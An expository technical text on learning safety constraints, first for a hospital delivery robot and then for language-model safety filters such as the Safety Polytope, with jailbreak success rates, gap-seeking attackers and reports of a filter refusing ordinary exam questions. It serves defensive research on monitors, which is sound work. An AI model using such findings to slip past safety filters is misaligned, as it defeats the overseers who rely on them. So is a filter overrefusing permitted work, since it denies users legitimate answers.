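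For policies that make no random choices, the number of demonstrations is of order log|Π|/ε², up to further logarithms, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. This number doesn't grow with the length of the trip if the total cost of a trip is bounded. Running Rejectron separately at each step would multiply it by the square of the length, or 90,000 for a 300-step trip. If the expert sometimes acts at random, any learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε³ labelled demonstrations. The guarantee covers only the cost before the robot stops. Stopping may be more dangerous than continuing, for example in front of a fire door, so the hospital has to make sure that stopping is safe.

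#### People who look for gaps

A person who wants the robot to do something forbidden can search for a case that the constraints wrongly permit and then repeat it. An error rate of 1% on ordinary cases gives no protection against this, because the robot may then meet only that case. The ratio B may be infinite, and a conformal threshold that the hospital calibrated on ordinary unsafe cases no longer limits the miss rate.

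The closure resists such searches if the class is right, because it then gives no false permissions. Rejectron also has a guarantee against an attacker who uses knowledge of the constraint set to write the new cases, because Rejectron decides what to decline only after seeing the whole batch. Within the batch, copies of one mistake form a cluster that another member of the class would judge differently. A related method decides what to decline without using labels. In Goldwasser and colleagues' experiments with handwritten letters, its simplest version achieved high accuracy, and the cases it declined were mostly repeated mistakes, or capitals when it had trained only on lower-case letters.

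A delivery robot can rarely wait for a batch, though a nightly review could still catch the pattern afterwards. The batch also has to be large. For the box, the bound allows errors on up to 85% of a batch of 200 cases. For a batch of a million, it allows up to 1.8%, which is still 18,000 cases, and an attacker may need only one. Language-model filters face the same problem, since users can easily send many attempts.

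### When the rules change

So far only the mix of cases has changed, but the true safe set can change too. The hospital may change its rules, or the robot's brakes may wear, making a previously safe speed unsafe. Old labels can then be wrong even for new cases that look exactly like the old ones.

When a rule changes, the closure stays safe only if the new rule is looser. If the hospital raises the speed limit, the robot merely refuses some trips that are now safe. If the hospital lowers the limit from 1.2 to 1.0 metres per second, the robot will still be allowed to travel at 1.17 indefinitely, because old examples label that speed safe. After tightening a rule, the hospital has to remove the examples that break it or impose the new limit directly.

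Gradual change is harder because nobody announces it. Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini (2026), in *Finite sample learning of moving targets*, study a learner whose examples each carry the verdict that was right when someone labelled them. The distribution of cases stays fixed. Let μ be an upper limit on how often past verdicts, averaged over the sample, differ from the next one. The learner picks the constraint set that contradicts the fewest labels. With enough examples, its error under the next verdict is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

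4μ + ε.

The factor of 4 comes from adding two bounds of 2μ. With high probability, the current rules contradict at most a fraction 2μ of the old labels. The learned set contradicts as few labels as possible, so it also contradicts at most 2μ of them. The two can therefore disagree on at most 4μ of the sample, and ε allows for the difference between the sample and all cases.

If μ is 1%, the box needs about 211,000 examples for an error of at most 5%. Collecting them takes nearly three years, and the oldest labels may be badly out of date by then. With steady rule changes, μ stays within 1% only if those changes alter the verdict on at most about 0.7% of cases a year. A shorter record has fresher labels but fewer examples, so the hospital has to balance the two.

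The published formula also requires a lower limit on how much the rules change. With a lower limit of 0.1%, it gives 1.8 million examples, which would make slow change harder to follow than fast change. The formula needs this limit because its proof compares the old labels' errors with twice their true average. Comparing them with twice the upper limit instead proves the same result without a lower limit, and the count stays at 211,000.

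Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on simulated emergency braking, in which a car's brakes wear and its weight varies. A case consists of the distance to an obstacle and the square of the car's speed, and it is safe if the car can stop in time. They assumed μ was 2% and set ε to 1%, so the bound was 9%. The learner used 119,237 examples to find a boundary that misjudged about 2.4% of new cases on average over 500 simulated runs. After the researchers discarded the 95% of examples that could not affect the answer, computing the boundary took just over nine minutes.

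## A worked case: a safety filter for a language model

The robot has four readings, but nobody can list the measurements that separate safe texts from unsafe ones. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) instead uses the numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Its filter, the Safety Polytope, learns limits on these numbers and treats a text as unsafe if they exceed any limit.

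### How the filter works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The list has 4,096 numbers in two of the models Chen and colleagues used and 1,536 in the smallest. An encoder computes 16,384 features from the hidden state of one layer. Each feature is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with any negative result replaced by zero. A penalty during training keeps most features near zero, so that each active feature is more likely to reflect a single idea.

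A constraint gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and compares the total with a limit:

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄f₁₆₃₈₄ ≤ limit.

This is a half-space, like the robot's sloping speed limit but in 16,384 dimensions. The filter permits a text only if it meets every constraint, so the permitted region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

Training uses both safe and unsafe texts. A safe text has to meet every constraint by a set margin. Because breaking one constraint is enough to make a text unsafe, the method assigns each unsafe text to a single constraint, which it has to break by the same margin. Suppose the limit is 10 and the margin is 2. A safe text that scores 7 adds nothing to the loss, and one that scores 9 adds 1. An unsafe text assigned to this constraint adds 3 if it scores 9 and nothing if it scores 12 or more. Training adjusts the encoder, weights and limits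 in small steps to reduce the total loss.

The method first assigns each unsafe text to the constraint it breaks most. It then moves some texts to other constraints they also break, so that the texts aren't all assigned to a few constraints. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a similar design, with 16 constraints, to detect harmful or dishonest text.

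The idea came from CoCoRL, which permits only mixtures of demonstrated safe behaviour. Computing the set of all such mixtures, called a convex hull, from N texts represented by 4,096 numbers each would take time of order N²⁰⁴⁸, so Chen and colleagues train a classifier instead. The classifier lacks CoCoRL's guarantee against unsafe behaviour.

### Accuracy on familiar data

Chen and colleagues tested three models against attacks, meaning prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. For each model, they trained the filter on 80% of the strings from the three attack methods that worked best against that model, then evaluated the filter on nine methods. They also trained an ordinary neural classifier of the same size.

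| Model | Safety Polytope, test accuracy | Ordinary neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% |

These are measurements on familiar data, and it's hard to put a margin of error on them. Each training example is a single token, labelled according to the whole reply, so examples from the same reply aren't independent, just as the robot's ten readings a second aren't. Chen and colleagues don't report the number of strings.

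Chen and colleagues also trained the filter on BeaverTails, the safety dataset on which language-model labellers often disagree. Across all categories combined, the polytope reached 80% to 82% accuracy and the neural classifier 83% to 84%. A single constraint came within two points of the full polytope on every model. For separate harm categories, they compared seven different numbers of constraints. The accuracy they report for Llama2-7B in each category is the best of the seven on the test data, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

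In July 2026, Uehara, Imai and colleagues reported in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* that two constraints are enough for 12 of the 14 harm categories on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. They first train the encoder, without safety labels, to produce features from which the original hidden state can be rebuilt. They then cluster the unsafe texts and start with one constraint per cluster.

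The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 96% to 99% per category, but the detailed results give 94.9% for misinformation and no figure for sexual content. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy is lowest for misinformation, at 69% to 73% depending on how training starts. On the same model, accuracy in the child abuse category falls from 93.1% with five constraints to 83.3% with two.

Uehara and colleagues choose the number of clusters by comparing distances within clusters with distances between them, which is only possible with at least two clusters. The result therefore doesn't show that two constraints are better than one.

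### What the capacity bounds require

A half-space in n features has VC dimension n + 1, which is 16,385 here. For the overlap of k sets from a class of dimension d, Blumer and colleagues bound the dimension by 2dk log₂(3k). With two half-spaces, this gives

2 × 16,385 × 2 × log₂6 ≈ 169,000.

At an error tolerance of 5%, dividing the dimension by ε gives 3.4 million examples, ignoring constants. The full dimension bound for consistent learners requires 76 million. Counting labellings directly in the same proof reduces this to about 16 million, because two half-spaces can label a group of cases in at most the square of the number of ways that one half-space can.

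Uehara and colleagues trained their combined filter, which covers all 14 categories, on 268,370 texts. That is about one sixtieth of the 16 million, and about ten times the 27,000 examples that, by Devroye and Lugosi's lower bound, any learner would need in the worst case. So the theory does not determine whether 268,370 examples are enough for two half-spaces.

But the combined filter uses 36 constraints, which raises the count from 16 million examples to about 400 million. These counts also treat the encoder as fixed, although training adjusts it. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the encoder has about 67 million weights. The VC dimension of such a network can be of the same order as its number of weights, which would mean more than a billion examples, ignoring constant factors. Dropping the encoder would reduce the count, but in Chen and colleagues' tests on Ministral-8B, attacks succeeded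 51.5% of the time on average without the encoder, compared with 1.7% with it.

Chen and colleagues give a different bound, based on the margin γ between the texts and the boundary. For t constraints, the number of examples is of order

(1/ε²) × ((t log t / γ²) × log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Like the earlier margin bound, this formula doesn't depend on the number of features, but the general theorem behind it has large constants. The expression t log t / γ² estimates the fat-shattering dimension, which replaces VC dimension here, and at ε = 5% the theorem requires about 114 million examples for each unit of that dimension. Chen and colleagues state that the bound assumes a restricted kind of encoder, perfect separation of safe from unsafe texts, and a training method that finds the separating polytope. Uehara and colleagues' combined polytope misjudges 6% of its test texts, so at least one of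 the last two assumptions probably fails in practice.

None of these bounds gives a useful guarantee for the published filters.

### How error falls with more labels

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how many labels a filter needs when it is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels, and tested each on 36,000 examples. Their training texts come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, which makes the task hard enough for extra labels to help.

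They measure error as the probability that a probe ranks a random safe text as more dangerous than a random unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5. For a model with N billion parameters and D labels, they fit the formula

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D√N),

where the floor is the error that remains however many labels the probe gets. On one family of models, with a probe that judges whether statements are true, B is 3,400 and the floor is 0.15/N^0.22. Half of the possible improvement takes about 8,200 labels on a model with half a billion parameters and 240 on one with 72 billion. With a million labels, the error is still 0.18 on the smaller model and 0.056 on the larger.

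For a model with seven billion parameters, the formula gives a floor of 0.098 and an excess above it of about 517/D when D, the number of labels, is large. The probe learns far faster than a bound based on its 100,352 weights would suggest. With 268,370 labels, the excess would be only 0.002, so further labelling would achieve almost nothing. The constants vary between tasks and model families, so this is only a rough guide to the Safety Polytope. When Wu and Wei predicted a larger model's error from smaller ones, they came within 0.02 in 72% of cases, so such predictions are useful for planning but not guaranteed.

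Some probes need far fewer labels. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. For most of the probes that detect harmful replies, performance on the main model levelled off at 110 to 350 conversations. Probes that check whether a reply follows the user's instructions needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590.

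The difference comes mainly from how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on another. When trained and tested on a single kind, probes for all three concepts in the study made half of their improvement with about 7 to 11 examples. But the ways of failing to follow an instruction have little in common, so examples of one kind help less with the others. A filter's developers may gain more from a few dozen examples of a missing kind than from another hundred thousand of the kinds they already have.

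### What the held-out test supports

Uehara and colleagues tested their combined polytope on 29,414 texts, about half of them unsafe. It permitted 5.2% of the unsafe texts and refused 6.8% of the safe ones. If the test texts are independent and nobody used them to tune the filter, the 95% intervals are roughly 4.8% to 5.6% for false permissions and 6.4% to 7.2% for false refusals.

The test therefore estimates the error rates precisely, and they are well above the 1% tolerance used for the robot. Some of the errors may be disagreements about the correct label. But if answers to the same question appear in both the training and the test data, the filter will do worse on new questions than it did on the test.

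An even split between safe and unsafe texts also hides how the filter would behave in use. Suppose one message in 1,000 is unsafe. Out of a million messages, the filter would permit 52 unsafe ones and refuse the other 948, along with about 68,000 safe ones.

Overall accuracy can also favour the wrong design. Uehara and colleagues tried cylinder-shaped constraints, which scored 95.0% against the polytope's 94.0%. But the cylinders permitted 8.3% of unsafe texts and scored higher only because they refused just 1.7% of safe ones.

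### Unfamiliar texts and attacks

Chen and colleagues' attack tests are the main evidence about unfamiliar attacks. In these tests, the filter makes the smallest change to the hidden state that meets the constraints, rather than refusing the request, and the model continues from there. The table separates out the attack methods that, judging by the published success rates, were not among the three used for training.

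| Model | Average success, all nine methods | Five methods not used in training | One method from a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% → 0.3% | 0–1.8% → 0% | 60% → 2% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% → 3.3% | 34–48% → 1.1–2.8% | 100% → 14% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% → 11.8% | 4–18% → 0.2–1.2% | 100% → 100% |

The tests with the five methods are weak evidence about the filter on Llama2-7B, because those methods hardly worked on that model even without the filter. The results for Ministral-8B are much better evidence that the constraints carry over to new attacks. However, Chen and colleagues note that the filter made this model's replies incoherent under many attacks, and an incoherent reply would normally count as a failed attack. On Qwen2-1.5B, the filter gave no protection against the method from the other benchmark. That method accounts for most of the 11.8% average success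 rate, since the other eight methods succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

The ordinary neural classifier was more accurate on the test data but worse at stopping attacks when used in the same way, so classification accuracy is a poor guide to protection against them. With this classifier, attacks still succeeded 5.1%, 40.5% and 16.4% of the time on the three models.

The filter can also mistake unfamiliar safe texts for unsafe ones. When Chen and colleagues made it refuse instead of adjusting the hidden state, Ministral-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The filter had learned from attack strings and was refusing ordinary exam questions.

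Uehara and colleagues compared Qwen2-1.5B with and without a polytope on a benchmark of 482 prompts. With the polytope, the share of harmful prompts blocked rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, a difference of at most eight prompts, while the share of helpful prompts allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%. They did not test attacks or prompts unlike their training data.

A detector can also do worse on texts from a dataset it wasn't trained on. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that predicts from the first token of a reply whether the whole reply will be harmful. They measured it with F1, a score that is 100 when there are no misses and no false alarms. Averaged over five datasets, F1 was 73 on one model and 77 on another when training and test texts came from the same dataset. It fell to 52 and 63 when they came from different ones.

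### Filters with a proof or a statistical guarantee

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that three toxic-text classifiers refuse everything in a harmful region. They drew boxes around the hidden states of 10,000 harmful texts. Each classifier ends with a weighted sum, so its lowest score in a box is at a corner that a computer can find directly. The proof failed for every classifier because the boxes contained a point that it would permit. This doesn't show that an attack exists, because there may be no text whose hidden state is at that point.

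The boxes were also too small. In a separate check on the largest classifier, based on Llama-3.1-8B, a box around 9,900 harmful texts contained only 23% of new ones. The earlier argument about extreme readings makes this unsurprising. A box in 4,096 measurements has 8,192 sides, so as many as 8,192 of the texts may determine it, and up to about 83% of new texts may fall outside. (The argument assumes fixed axes, whereas Kezins and colleagues rotated theirs to fit the texts.)

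Conformal calibration gives positive but narrower guarantees. When *ConformalGuard* applied it to an email filter based on Claude Sonnet 4, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. The guarantee covers only the false-alarm limit. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates an upper bound on a language model's risk of harmful output. As with the robot's conformal threshold, neither guarantee holds against an attacker.

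The Safety Polytope could have a guarantee of this kind without more labels. Each text's score would be the largest amount by which it exceeds any of the filter's limits. Uehara and colleagues' test set contains about 14,700 unsafe texts, and the filter permits about 765 of them. Lowering the refusal threshold until the filter permits only about 125 would give 95% confidence that it permits at most 1% of unsafe texts, provided nobody had used the test texts to tune it. The published results don't show how many more safe texts the filter would then refuse. The guarantee would cover unsafe texts from the same source as BeaverTails, but not the attack that succeeded every time on Qwen2-1.5B.
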